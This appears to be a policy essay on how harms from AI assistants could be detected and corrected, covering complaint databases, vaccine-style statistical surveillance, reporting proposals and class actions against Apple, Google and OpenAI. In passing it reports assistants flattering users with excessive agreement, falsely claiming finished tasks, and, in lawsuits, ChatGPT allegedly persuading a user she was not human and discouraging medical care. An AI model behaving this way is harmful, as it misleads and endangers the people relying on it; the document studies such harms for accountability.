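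*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used 687,241 published narratives to study how people use AI to write complaints. Without new narratives, outside researchers will also find it much harder to test the CFPB's claim that AI is responsible for the surge in complaints.

The companies can still read every complaint about themselves, so those that want to find their faults still can. The decision mainly makes it harder for outsiders to notice patterns that a company would rather ignore.

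### What a database for AI assistants would need

A similar system for AI assistants would need a law requiring developers to reply and an agency that could investigate developers whose replies were on time but useless. Experian's record suggests that such an agency matters at least as much as the law.

A complaint form for AI assistants would also need categories that fit the product. The CFPB's form sorts complaints by financial products such as mortgages and credit cards, which don't cover an assistant giving someone the wrong refund deadline. A form for assistants could ask whether the problem was a wrong fact, a false claim to have finished a task, excessive agreement, or billing. To turn the counts into rates, the agency would need developers to estimate how many conversations each category could apply to, much as Dou and Roh divided complaints by the number of mortgages.

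The complaint should also include the conversation. Dai and colleagues suggest that a report about ChatGPT contain a transcript with the user's own notes. The transcript would show the developer exactly what the assistant did and offer some protection against invented complaints, because the developer could check whether the conversation was in its records. This check would be imperfect, since some users will have deleted the conversation and others might have provoked the bad answer on purpose. The agency would have to keep most transcripts private because they may contain intimate details about the user or other people.

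In the refund example, 100,000 people have lost $30 each and 100 of them report the error. With the conversations attached, the developer could quickly see that the assistant had given the same wrong deadline in all 100 cases, even if the users named different shops. But it could also pay those 100 people $30 each, $3,000 in total, and report monetary relief for every complaint. Its public record would look perfect even though the other 99,900 people got nothing and the assistant was still giving the wrong deadline. To prevent this, the reply form could include questions about whether the developer had found the cause, whether it had corrected it and how many other users were affected. The developer could estimate the number of other users by searching its conversations for the same mistake.

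The quarrel example would seldom lead to a complaint, since the user is pleased and the sister does not suspect that an assistant was involved. Even if she did, she would have no transcript to attach. The CFPB's rules also let a company return a complaint if it cannot confirm that the person is a customer, so a system modeled on the CFPB's might reject hers. Accepting complaints from people close to users would help in cases like the one in Utah, where a mother knew that her son was using ChatGPT. For an ordinary quarrel, a complaint is most likely to come from a user who later regrets what they said and still has the conversation. The developer might reasonably reply that its assistant had only the user's side of the story, but if the agency received hundreds of such complaints under "excessive agreement", it could ask why the assistant had not told users about that limitation.

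## Statistical analysis of harm reports, from vaccines to AI assistants

A complaint database may hold thousands of reports, with only a few about the same fault, so the people who run it need a way to tell a real pattern from chance. Drug and vaccine regulators have faced this problem for decades, and researchers have begun to adapt the regulators' methods to AI. These methods can find a fault from surprisingly few reports, but only if people notice the harm and someone knows how many people were exposed.

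### How voluntary reports revealed a vaccine side effect

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration, is the US government's early-warning system for vaccine side effects. Patients, parents, doctors and manufacturers can report any illness that follows a vaccination, even if the vaccine is unlikely to have caused it. Trained coders label each report with standard medical terms, so analysts can count cases of the same illness even when people describe it differently.

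In 2021, reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) helped to show that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19 raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, particularly in young men. *Myocarditis and Other Cardiovascular Complications of the mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines* states that VAERS received 127,496 reports of adverse events between December 2020 and May 2021, and that fewer than one in 1,000 were labelled as myocarditis. Doctors in several countries had described individual cases, but these were too few to show how large the risk was or who faced it.

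Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, analysed the reports up to August 2021, by which time 192 million people had received 354 million doses. CDC staff reviewed 1,991 reports of myocarditis, using medical records where available, and found that 1,626 met the agency's definition of the illness. The researchers divided the number of cases in each group by the number of doses it had received. They compared this rate with the rate expected in an ordinary week, estimated from insurance claims for 2017 to 2019. The table covers the seven days after a second Pfizer dose.

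| Group | Reported cases per million doses | Expected cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| Males aged 16–17 | 105.9 | 1.3 |
| Males aged 18–24 | 52.4 | 1.8 |
| Males aged 30–39 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Males aged 50–64 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Females aged 16–17 | 11.0 | 0.4 |

Boys of 16 and 17 had about 79 times the expected rate, while men over 50 had no excess. An analyst who looked only at the total would have found fewer than five cases per million doses and missed how much the rate varied by age.

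VAERS misses many cases. Medical Xpress (2022) notes that the myocarditis rates from VAERS may be too low because it relies on people to report cases, whereas a second American system looks for them. In Spain, *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* compared health records in the Valencia region with reports to the local drug safety centre. Only 27.5 percent of post-vaccination cases of this serious nerve disorder had been reported. The study also cites earlier research in which the figure ranged from 12 to 64 percent, depending on the vaccine. A difference that large could make one vaccine look five times as dangerous as an equally safe one. It could easily create or hide a twofold excess, though it could not explain a 79-fold one.

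An AI complaint database would start with much less information than the vaccine researchers had. They knew roughly how many doses each age group had received, could check a diagnosis, and could estimate how common myocarditis was before the pandemic. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people ask ChatGPT about refund deadlines, and no insurance records show how many people missed refunds before they could ask an assistant.

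Analysts can partly make up for missing exposure figures by comparing reports with other reports. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* applied four such measures to VAERS, including the proportional reporting ratio, which is simple enough to adapt to AI. Suppose 3 percent of reports about a new model mention refund deadlines, compared with 0.5 percent of reports about older models. The ratio is six, which would justify a closer look at the new model. But the ratio would stay at one if every model made the same mistake, and it would fall if users of the new model began complaining about something else.

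### When one group sends more than its share of reports

Myocarditis came to light partly because so many of the reports concerned young men. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of observation into a general test, which flags a group when its share of reports is more than β times its share of users, where β is a chosen factor. Jessica Dai, the first author, also led the study of Reddit posts and the proposal for permanent reporting systems discussed earlier.

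A group may send many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. The researchers therefore add a second number, *b*, which limits how much the group might over-report. If its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most *b* times the average ratio, then:

*relative risk ≥ β / b*

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Suppose people over 65 make up 10 percent of an assistant's users but send 20 percent of the reports, so β is 20/10, or 2. If they over-report by at most 25 percent, *b* is 1.25 and their relative risk is at least 2/1.25, or 1.6.

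The formula works because reports per user equal harms per user multiplied by reports per harm. Suppose an assistant has a million users, 100,000 of them over 65, and 1,000 reports come in, 200 of them from the over-65s. If ten harms produce one report on average, there were 10,000 harms, affecting 1 percent of users (assuming no one was harmed more than once). If ten harms to over-65s produce 1.25 reports, their 200 reports represent 1,600 harms, affecting 1.6 percent of the group. If they report less readily than that, the true figure is higher.

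The number of reports per harm includes mistaken and dishonest reports, so *b* depends on more than people's willingness to complain. Analysts can't calculate *b* from the reports alone, so they have to assume a value or find other evidence, such as a survey that asks people whether they were harmed and whether they reported it.

Dai and colleagues also derive a formula for a group's absolute rate of harm, which needs stronger assumptions. In their example, a group sends 1.5 times as many reports as its share of users would predict. If its unharmed members report at the average rate for all users and its harmed members report at twice that rate, half the group was harmed. But if the harmed members reported at six times the average rate, the same number of reports would imply that only a tenth of the group was harmed. Without good evidence about reporting rates, the formula can support very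 different conclusions.

### Why daily checks need a stricter test

A developer would want to check its reports every day and act as soon as a problem appeared. But an ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks once, at a fixed amount of data. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm, and an analyst who keeps looking long enough will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong. Testing many groups also increases the number of false alarms. With a 5 percent error rate, tests on 115 unaffected groups would produce about six on average.

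Dai and colleagues tried three tests designed for continuous checking. The one that performed best overall works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and bets, report by report, that the group is over-represented. If it isn't, the bets don't make money on average, so the pot is unlikely ever to become large. The analyst flags a group only when its pot reaches 290 dollars, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm across 29 groups below 10 percent.

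Suppose the analyst wants to know whether people over 65 send more than 15 percent of reports, or 1.5 times their share of users. In one simple version of the bet, each report from someone over 65 increases the pot by 34 percent and every other report shrinks it by 6 percent. If people over 65 send exactly 15 percent of the reports, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If they send 20 percent, the pot typically grows to 290 dollars after about 600 reports. The real test adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

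The number of reports needed rises slowly as more groups are checked. With 115 groups instead of 29, the pot would have to reach 1,150 dollars, but because it grows by multiplication, this would take only about 150 more reports in the same example.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on the real sequence of myocarditis reports in VAERS, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alert only to 5 April, after 80 reports.

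The official investigation took longer and used many more cases. *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?* reports that the CDC had identified 1,226 cases in VAERS by 11 June, and *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* says the agency assessed the vaccines' benefits and risks in light of myocarditis on 23 June. The test had an advantage, however, because the researchers knew from the start to look for myocarditis and divide the reports by age and sex, while the CDC had to discover the problem and check the diagnoses.

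The early alert would also have left open whether the vaccine was responsible. Sixty-one reports could establish that young men were over-represented among the cases, but young men develop myocarditis more often than women or older men even without a vaccine, according to the expected rates calculated by Oster and colleagues. An investigation of an AI assistant could run into the same difficulty, since older people may miss more refund deadlines than younger people whatever source of advice they use.

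The second trial used American mortgage data from 2019, in which an earlier investigation had found racial disparities. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. They divided 183,000 refused applicants at three large lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They had no real complaints, so they simulated reports in three ways. In the most favourable version, the people with the strongest finances were the most likely to report a refusal. In another, everyone reported. In the least favourable, the people with the weakest finances were the most likely to report, so most reports were about refusals that did not count as harms.

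The table shows how many reports the betting test needed, on average, before it flagged a group.

| β | Strongest applicants report most | Everyone reports | Weakest applicants report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The first group flagged did have a higher risk, between 1.65 and 1.98 times the average depending on the settings. Misleading reports made the test faster, but the groups it found were less severely affected. The researchers suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, because higher values can require many reports. Even low values could require too many reports for an AI assistant. The 100 people who report the refund error in the earlier example would probably be too few to reveal disparities this modest.

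### What the test can miss

The test is guaranteed to limit the chance of wrongly concluding that a group is over-represented among reports, but inferring harm from reports also depends on *b*. One of the mortgage simulations shows what happens when *b* is wrong. The researchers wanted to find groups with at least 1.2 times the average risk, and they set β at 1.6, which assumed that no group over-reported by more than a third. But when the weakest applicants were the most likely to report, one group's ratio of reports to harms was 2.7 times the average. The fastest of the three tests then flagged groups whose risk averaged only 1.05 times that of other applicants.

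Raval compared fraud victims in different areas and found that complaint rates can vary widely in practice too. If the over-65s in the first example send 2.5 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their 20 percent of reports is consistent with a risk only 0.8 times the average. A developer that trusted the original figure could spend its time on the wrong group.

A group that never notices the harm is even harder to find. If under-25s made up 30 percent of users and received most of an assistant's bad advice about quarrels, but liked the flattery and sent only 5 percent of the reports, the test would not flag them, because it flags only groups that send disproportionately many reports. It might instead flag an older group whose members recognised the flattery and were less affected by it. No choice of β would solve this, and the value of *b* hardly matters if a group sends no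 reports.

The test can also miss a fault that harms everyone equally. If the assistant gives the wrong refund deadline to all kinds of users at the same rate, and they are equally likely to complain, each group's share of reports will match its share of users. To find this fault, an analyst would have to compare the number of reports with the usual number.

### Finding the refund error among other reports

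Suppose a developer normally receives 1,000 reports a week about all sorts of problems. If the reports arrive independently, the weekly total will have a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The 100 reports about refunds, arriving in a single week, would raise the total by about three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a rise that large in roughly one week in 1,000, so the developer should investigate.

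With 10,000 ordinary reports a week, the standard deviation is 100. The same 100 reports now raise the total by only one standard deviation, and a rise at least that large happens by chance about one week in six. The assistant has done just as much harm, but the increase is now hard to distinguish from chance variation. Real report counts vary more than this calculation assumes, because a viral post or an organised campaign can produce hundreds of reports at once, and AI tools make it easy to write many versions of one complaint.

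Sorting the reports by subject helps far more than collecting more of them. If only four reports in an ordinary week concern refund deadlines, the standard deviation for that subject is two, and 100 extra reports in that week would stand out clearly. If the extra reports were instead spread evenly over a year, at about two a week, no single week would look unusual, but the year's total would be nearly seven standard deviations above normal. Similarly, analysts could find myocarditis among more than 100,000 reports because coders had given each case the same label.

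AI complaints have no standard list of diagnoses, so someone has to decide how to sort them into topics. The Reddit study by Dai and colleagues used a program that learns topics from past posts. The program raises alerts when a topic becomes more common, and it also checks whether the old topics still describe new posts well. In three years, the topics failed this check only three times, and each time the program learned new ones.

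The results depended heavily on the choice of topics. In March 2023, the program had already found a topic about using ChatGPT as a therapist. The researchers never got an alert when they monitored posts with that version, probably because it described later posts about therapy too poorly. The alert of October 2024 came from a version the program learned in April 2024. A system that began with a poor definition of "excessive agreement" could likewise miss many of the relevant reports it received.

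People's views of what is worth posting about also change. Among Reddit posts seeking help, the share asking for guidance on how to use ChatGPT fell from 61 percent in January 2023 to 26 percent in November 2025, while the share saying it did not work as expected rose from 17 to 32 percent. The product may have developed more faults, but people had also learned what to expect from it. Dai and colleagues interpret the decline in posts about programming partly as a sign that this use had become routine. Fewer reports about an old fault could therefore mean users have grown used to it.

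The researchers now run a public website that updates the analysis daily. It is a small working example of continuous monitoring by outsiders, but it relies on posts that people wrote for other Reddit users, and the researchers cannot make OpenAI respond.

### Proposals for permanent reporting systems

A dedicated reporting system could collect the information that Reddit posts leave out. Dai and colleagues propose such systems, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with a particular AI system, the organisation in charge analyses the reports together, and certain results lead to action. The table adapts three of their examples.

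| Product | Who collects reports | What a report contains | What triggers action | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (VAERS) | Government agencies | The vaccine, the illness and details of the patient | An illness appears unusually often | More research, a public warning |
| AI note-taker for doctors | The hospital system that uses it | The doctor's comments, the AI's draft and the doctor's edits | A type of error that could endanger patients | Feedback to the developer, guidance for doctors |
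| ChatGPT (imagined) | OpenAI | The conversation and the user's notes | Dangerous behaviour on a wide scale | Return to an earlier model, a review of the tests that missed the fault |

The note-taker, a real product, drafts a medical record from the conversation between doctor and patient. Researchers grouped doctors' comments to find recurring mistakes, such as errors about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. Doctors can report these errors because they can compare the draft with the conversation they heard. The hospital cannot change the software, but it can warn its staff and, as a customer, put pressure on the developer. Someone who asks a free assistant about a refund has no correct answer to check the reply against and no institution to take up the complaint.

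A report can cover a series of answers, and someone other than the user can submit it. Dai and colleagues imagine someone reporting that a model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The form could also ask how serious the problem was and what a better answer would have been, which might help a developer distinguish bad advice from honest but unwelcome answers.

The organisation in charge also has to decide what evidence it needs before it acts. It might use a strict statistical test for a harm it already has in mind, such as discrimination, or let software group the reports and have staff look for anything worrying. A strict test is less likely to raise a false alarm, but it can only detect a harm that someone thought to test for. A developer could start with the looser approach and run a formal test once a pattern appeared, as long as it tested the pattern on new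 reports rather than the ones that had suggested it.

To encourage reporting, the organisation could pay for reports that lead it to a real fault, or publish summaries so that users can see whether others have had the same experience. Summaries might reassure someone unsure whether a problem was worth mentioning. But they could also prompt people to describe their experience in terms of an already popular complaint, so that their reports would no longer be independent evidence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that organised groups might flood a system with reports, much as they do with online reviews.

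### What happened when Mozilla collected reports about YouTube

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tried something similar in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that collected information about videos they regretted watching on YouTube. The combined data showed two patterns that a single viewer could not have discovered. According to Dai and colleagues, YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English were the worst affected.

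YouTube responded publicly to the findings but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations because of them. Mozilla could not inspect the system, so it could not show that anyone had corrected the fault it found. The project also depended on viewers who regretted what they had seen, so it would have missed a video that persuaded someone of something false and left them satisfied.

A later project, FairFare, had a clearer effect. It collects information from ride-hailing drivers to show how much they earn and whether the companies underpay them. According to Dai and colleagues, the results helped drivers to organise and directly influenced legislation. Drivers may be better placed than viewers to use such evidence, because they lose money they can measure and share an interest in recovering it. People who each lost one 30-dollar refund have much less reason to organise.

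Outside projects like these often rely on grants and may not last. UberCheats, an earlier browser extension that had won praise, no longer exists. In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that met their definition.

### Which harms should developers have to report?

Longpre and colleagues (2025) surveyed existing ways of disclosing flaws in AI systems and designed a sample reporting process. Dai and colleagues point out that these methods are often designed to fix one flaw at a time. That can work well for small harms if each report describes a reproducible fault, such as an assistant giving the same wrong refund deadline every time. It works less well when an assistant sides with users slightly too often, because any one of its answers might be defensible.

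In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues examine reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. They recommend that governments at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, and accept voluntary reports of lesser harms. They fear that a broader duty would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports and encourage companies to comply superficially. In aviation, people who report safety problems receive some protection from lawsuits and penalties, and they suggest that similar protections could persuade AI companies to be more open.

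This division makes sense for a regulator with few staff, but it leaves small harms to users, who often fail to notice them. Gailmard and colleagues recognise this problem and the need for figures on exposure. Developers could estimate how many conversations concern a subject such as consumer rights and publish how often sampled answers about it are wrong, without having to report each 30-dollar mistake.

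*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the decisions behind any harm-reporting system: which events count, what information reports contain, who must or may submit them, and who receives the results. Existing AI databases and laws mostly exclude small harms through their definitions of which events count.

The organisers of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, encourage people to submit an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. But according to Dai and colleagues, such collections consist largely of news events about any AI system. In one entry, police in New Orleans had used facial recognition software that the city had banned. The entry records this misuse but not how often the software made mistakes. A similar collection run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes its cases from news headlines. A newspaper is unlikely to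 report that someone missed a refund, and counting headlines would not show how many other people had missed one.

The reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on advanced models, depend on how serious an event is. Under either law, a developer would probably not have to report 100,000 separate losses of $30. High thresholds help officials concentrate on emergencies, but a developer can comply fully without counting its small mistakes.

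Article 85 of the AI Act allows anyone who has reason to believe that a company has broken the Act to complain to the national market surveillance authority, even if they have not suffered a serious incident. But an ordinary wrong answer about a refund will seldom break the Act, and the article does not entitle people who complain to compensation. If people complained anyway, their complaints would be divided among the authorities of 27 countries, which could hide a pattern just as separate state hotlines could in the United States.

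## Class actions, from Apple's Siri to ChatGPT

A few users in the United States can bring a class action on behalf of millions without waiting for a regulator to act on their complaints. This gives a company a stronger reason to act than a single 30-dollar claim would. Apple and Google have both agreed to large settlements over voice assistants that recorded people by accident. But Apple changed its practices soon after a newspaper exposed them, more than five years before it settled. Suits over bad advice from chatbots are also much harder to combine than suits over recordings.

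### How one lawsuit can cover millions of people

A class action begins with one or a few named plaintiffs and a law firm that usually is paid only if it wins. They ask a judge to certify a class, which means letting them sue on behalf of everyone who fits a written description, such as all US buyers of a certain phone. If the judge agrees, the outcome binds every member who does not opt out, including people who have never heard of the case. Most cases end in a settlement, which the judge must approve as fair. An administrator then contacts the members, and those who want money usually have to file a claim.

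Under the federal rules, however, a class can normally sue for money only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. Dov Grunschlag, a lawyer interviewed in Psychiatric Times' *Can a Class Action Lawsuit Force Big AI to Make Chatbots Safer?* (2025), expects AI companies to argue that users' conversations, states of mind and results vary too much for a single case. He adds that a court can take years just to decide whether a class is appropriate.

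Each member also needs a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court ruled that the rest could not claim damages in federal court for the false alerts, because a mistake that stayed in TransUnion's files had not harmed them. By the same reasoning, people who lost 30 dollars by believing a wrong refund deadline could sue, but not people who asked out of curiosity.

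A company can often rule out class actions in its terms of use. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T for charging them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract required individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. California's courts had refused to enforce such terms when a company allegedly cheated many customers out of small sums. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrode the California rule. Justice Stephen Breyer objected that no rational lawyer would take the case for a share of $30.22, and cited Posner's remark about who sues for $30.

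Even when a class action succeeds, most people do not collect their money. A 2019 FTC study of consumer settlements found that in the median case, 9 percent of the people notified filed a claim. The average weighted by the number of people in each case was 4 percent, because the largest settlements tended to have the lowest claim rates.

### What users of AI assistants agree to

OpenAI's terms include an arbitration clause. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* requires users to give the company 60 days to resolve a dispute informally before either side can begin arbitration. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that the version of OpenAI's terms in effect since January 2026 also waives class actions. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account or of a change to the arbitration terms. Few people are likely to opt out, since they would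 have to think about suing before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic's position is less clear. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in the Claude.ai terms under which users give up class actions and accept arbitration, but its summary, which may describe a different version of the terms, says disputes go to the courts of San Francisco. According to the summary, Anthropic limits its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months. That limit would not affect a $30 claim, but it could greatly reduce a claim for a serious loss.

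X, the social network that offers the assistant Grok, also bars class actions and limits its liability to $100 per dispute, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Google's general terms have long sent disputes to courts in California rather than to arbitration, which makes a class action easier to bring. None of these clauses would stop a state attorney general from suing, because the state never agreed to them.

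Some law firms respond to arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual cases at once. The company usually must pay part of the cost of each case, and its share can exceed the amount in dispute, so it may prefer to settle. But every claimant has to sign up, which leaves out the 80,000 people in the refund example who never noticed their loss. Arbitration is also private, so other users may never learn what the company got wrong.

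### How Siri's accidental recordings led to a settlement

Siri is supposed to start recording when someone says a phrase such as "Hey Siri" or presses a button, but it sometimes mistakes another sound for the phrase. In July 2019 a source told *The Guardian* that contractors regularly heard private conversations while checking Siri's performance. Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) reports that they heard medical details, crimes and sexual encounters. The contractors listened to fewer than 1 percent of each day's recordings, but the people in them had no way of knowing.

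| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July 2019 | *The Guardian* publishes its report |
| By 2 August 2019 | Apple suspends human review of recordings |
| 7 August 2019 | Fumiko Lopez files a class action |
| 28 August 2019 | Apple apologises and announces lasting changes |
| 31 December 2024 | Apple agrees to pay $95 million |
| September 2025 | The judge approves the settlement |
| January 2026 | Claimants receive their money |

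Apple promised in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) to stop keeping audio recordings by default. It would use them to improve Siri only if customers opted in, and only its own employees would listen. They would try to delete any recording Siri made by mistake.

Apple denied wrongdoing throughout the lawsuit. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. They had to swear that Siri had switched on by mistake at least once during a conversation they meant to keep private, so people who hadn't noticed Siri recording them could not honestly file a claim. The plaintiffs originally wanted to include other members of the owner's household, but the settlement covered only people who owned or bought a device.

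Court documents predicted that 3 to 5 percent of eligible people would claim, according to Fortune (2025). Levine (2026), in *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*, puts the actual rate at 2.6 percent, or about 2.19 million claims from 85.2 million eligible users, even though the administrator had sent more than 138 million emails. Claimants received $8.02 per device. CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?* reports that the payments looked unfamiliar on bank statements and reassures people that they were not a scam.

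The payments would have been far smaller if more people had claimed. Going by Levine's figures, about $60 million was left after lawyers' fees and other costs. Shared among everyone eligible, that would have come to about 70 cents each.

### What corrected Siri

The dates suggest that *The Guardian*'s report stopped the reviews. Consumer Reports (2019) covered their suspension on 2 August, five days before Lopez sued. Apple announced its longer-term changes three weeks after she sued, so the threat of damages may have influenced those, but Apple attributed them to customers' concern about the news reports.

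The settlement also required Apple to delete the individual recordings it had collected before October 2019, and to publish a webpage explaining how users could opt in to helping improve Siri and what data Apple stored from those who did. The deletion may matter to someone whose private conversation was still on Apple's servers. However, the settlement did not require Apple to make Siri switch on by mistake less often, although that fault had produced the recordings. Apple had its own reasons to improve this, since customers dislike an assistant that interrupts them.

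The contractor told *The Guardian* what was happening, roughly how often, and why customers would object, which is most of the information a correction signal should contain. Users could have reported very little of this because they did not know people were listening. A similar source inside an AI developer could expose a fault that users had not noticed, but only if staff knew about it, and they may not know, for example, that their assistant gives the wrong refund deadline.

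### The same dispute at Google

Google Assistant had much the same problem. On 10 July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported that people working for Google were listening to the Assistant's recordings. Its journalists reviewed more than a thousand recordings and found 153 that the devices should not have made, as PPC Land (2026) recounts. Users sued two weeks later. Two of the lawyers who led their case also led the one against Apple.

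Judge Beth Labson Freeman let people who had bought Google's devices sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition. She declined to certify classes of people whom the devices had recorded by mistake or whose recordings Google had shared with reviewers, probably partly because buyers had paid for similar products with similar promises, while the harm from a recording depends on who was speaking, what they said and what they had agreed to. The Siri plaintiffs' lawyers later cited her refusal as one of the risks that made a settlement attractive.

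Google agreed to pay $68 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by device buyers and by people who had been recorded (the privacy group). Buyers received four points for each device and people in the privacy group received one, to reflect the relative strength of their legal claims. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) estimates that buyers will get roughly $18 to $56 each and members of the privacy group $2 to $10. *Google Assistant $68M Settlement* (Levine, 2026) cites a higher estimate of $32 to $80 per device.

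About 1.49 million people filed claims. The administrator had estimated that 266 million people were eligible for the privacy group alone, so the claims rate was probably about half of 1 percent, below the 1 to 2 percent the administrator had predicted. Freeman approved the settlement on 13 October 2026, more than seven years after the suit began. A year earlier, Google had announced that it would replace the Assistant on its smart speakers with Gemini. A product can change many times during a case this long, and AI developers now release new models every few months.

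### Which complaints about chatbots fit a class action

Privacy complaints about chatbots suit class actions because a company often treats everyone's data the same way. In May 2026 Saje Lim sued OpenAI, alleging that code from Meta and Google on ChatGPT's website sent those companies the topics of users' queries and information that identified the users. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that Lim wants to represent users across the United States, with a separate group for California. A court could examine the code once and reach a conclusion for nearly everyone, although OpenAI's arbitration clause might prevent a class action.

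Advertising can also affect many people in the same way. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million over Siri AI features that arrived late. Buyers of certain iPhones can receive $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claim, according to Fortune (2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Settlement* (2026) reports that the judge set the final hearing for 24 February 2027. Buyers did not have to show that a missing feature had caused them a specific problem, because they had all bought a phone without features they had reason to expect.

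Suits over advice depend much more on each customer's circumstances. A bridal designer named Craddock sued OpenAI in July 2026 because she had relied on confidentiality agreements drafted by ChatGPT, which she says were incomplete and inconsistent. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) adds that she questioned the assistant from midnight until 5 a.m. about whether it was telling the truth, then asked it to sign a contract promising to do so. It produced an electronic signature described as binding. Another customer may have received a good agreement, or shown a bad one to a lawyer before using it.

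Many of the other suits concern far greater harm. Hannah Madden alleges that ChatGPT persuaded her that she was not human and encouraged her to quit her job and run up debts. According to Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a court in San Francisco joined her case with similar ones in February 2026. This lets one judge handle shared issues, such as how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. But unlike members of a class, each plaintiff still has a separate claim and has to prove what happened to them, which someone who lost 30 dollars could not afford to do.

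Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* in another case shows how much a claim can depend on one person's circumstances. Scott Winters, a pastor whose serious health problems began in 2022, gave ChatGPT his medical records and asked about dizzy spells and unusual sensations. It allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and appealed to his faith in God when reassuring him. In July 2025 he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. A court would have to consider his illnesses, his beliefs, the advice he received and whether he would otherwise have gone to hospital. Cases involving deaths raise similar questions. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. The suit relies on quotations from months of his conversations.

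Even so, an individual suit can ask for a correction that helps other people. Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to introduce safeguards, as well as pay him damages. His complaint also alleges that ChatGPT less often recommended seeing a doctor as their conversations became longer. OpenAI could test for this in other medical conversations whether or not he wins.

A class action over advice would therefore have a better chance if it focused on something the developer did to all users. Subscribers could argue that an advertisement exaggerated how reliable an assistant was and that they overpaid as a result. Their loss would be part of the subscription price, which a court could calculate for all of them at once. But such a case would compensate even subscribers who had received only good advice, and it would not help people who lost money following a free assistant's advice.

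### Fixed damages

Some laws set a minimum payment for each violation, known as statutory damages, which can make it worth suing over a harm that cost the victim very little. Lim is seeking $5,000 per violation, or three times users' actual losses. With fixed damages, users do not have to put a price on the exposure of a ChatGPT query, which few could do. If a court awarded $5,000 to each of one million users, OpenAI would owe $5 billion.

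An Illinois case against Apple shows how large class action damages can be. The state's biometric privacy law provides $1,000 to $5,000 per violation if a company collects voiceprints without written consent. In January 2026 a judge certified a class of 2.6 to 3.9 million Siri users in the state, according to Levine. At $1,000 each, damages for even 2.6 million users would total $2.6 billion, 27 times what Apple paid to settle claims covering 85 million people nationwide.

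California has applied this approach to chatbots. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. They have other duties towards children, such as reminding them to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

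Washington's HB 2225 also regulates companion chatbots, but it relies on the state's general Consumer Protection Act, which sets no minimum award. People can recover their actual losses and legal fees, and a judge can award up to three times the loss, within a limit. A $30 loss could therefore bring at most $90 in damages. The act covers harm to a person's business or property, but not to a relationship.

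Neither law requires an assistant to give correct refund deadlines or fair advice about a quarrel. SB 243's fixed damages are more likely to make developers add notices and safety procedures than to improve answers, since a court can check notices and procedures more easily than it can judge an answer. Arbitration clauses may still prevent users from suing as a class, even where a state law gives each of them the right to sue.

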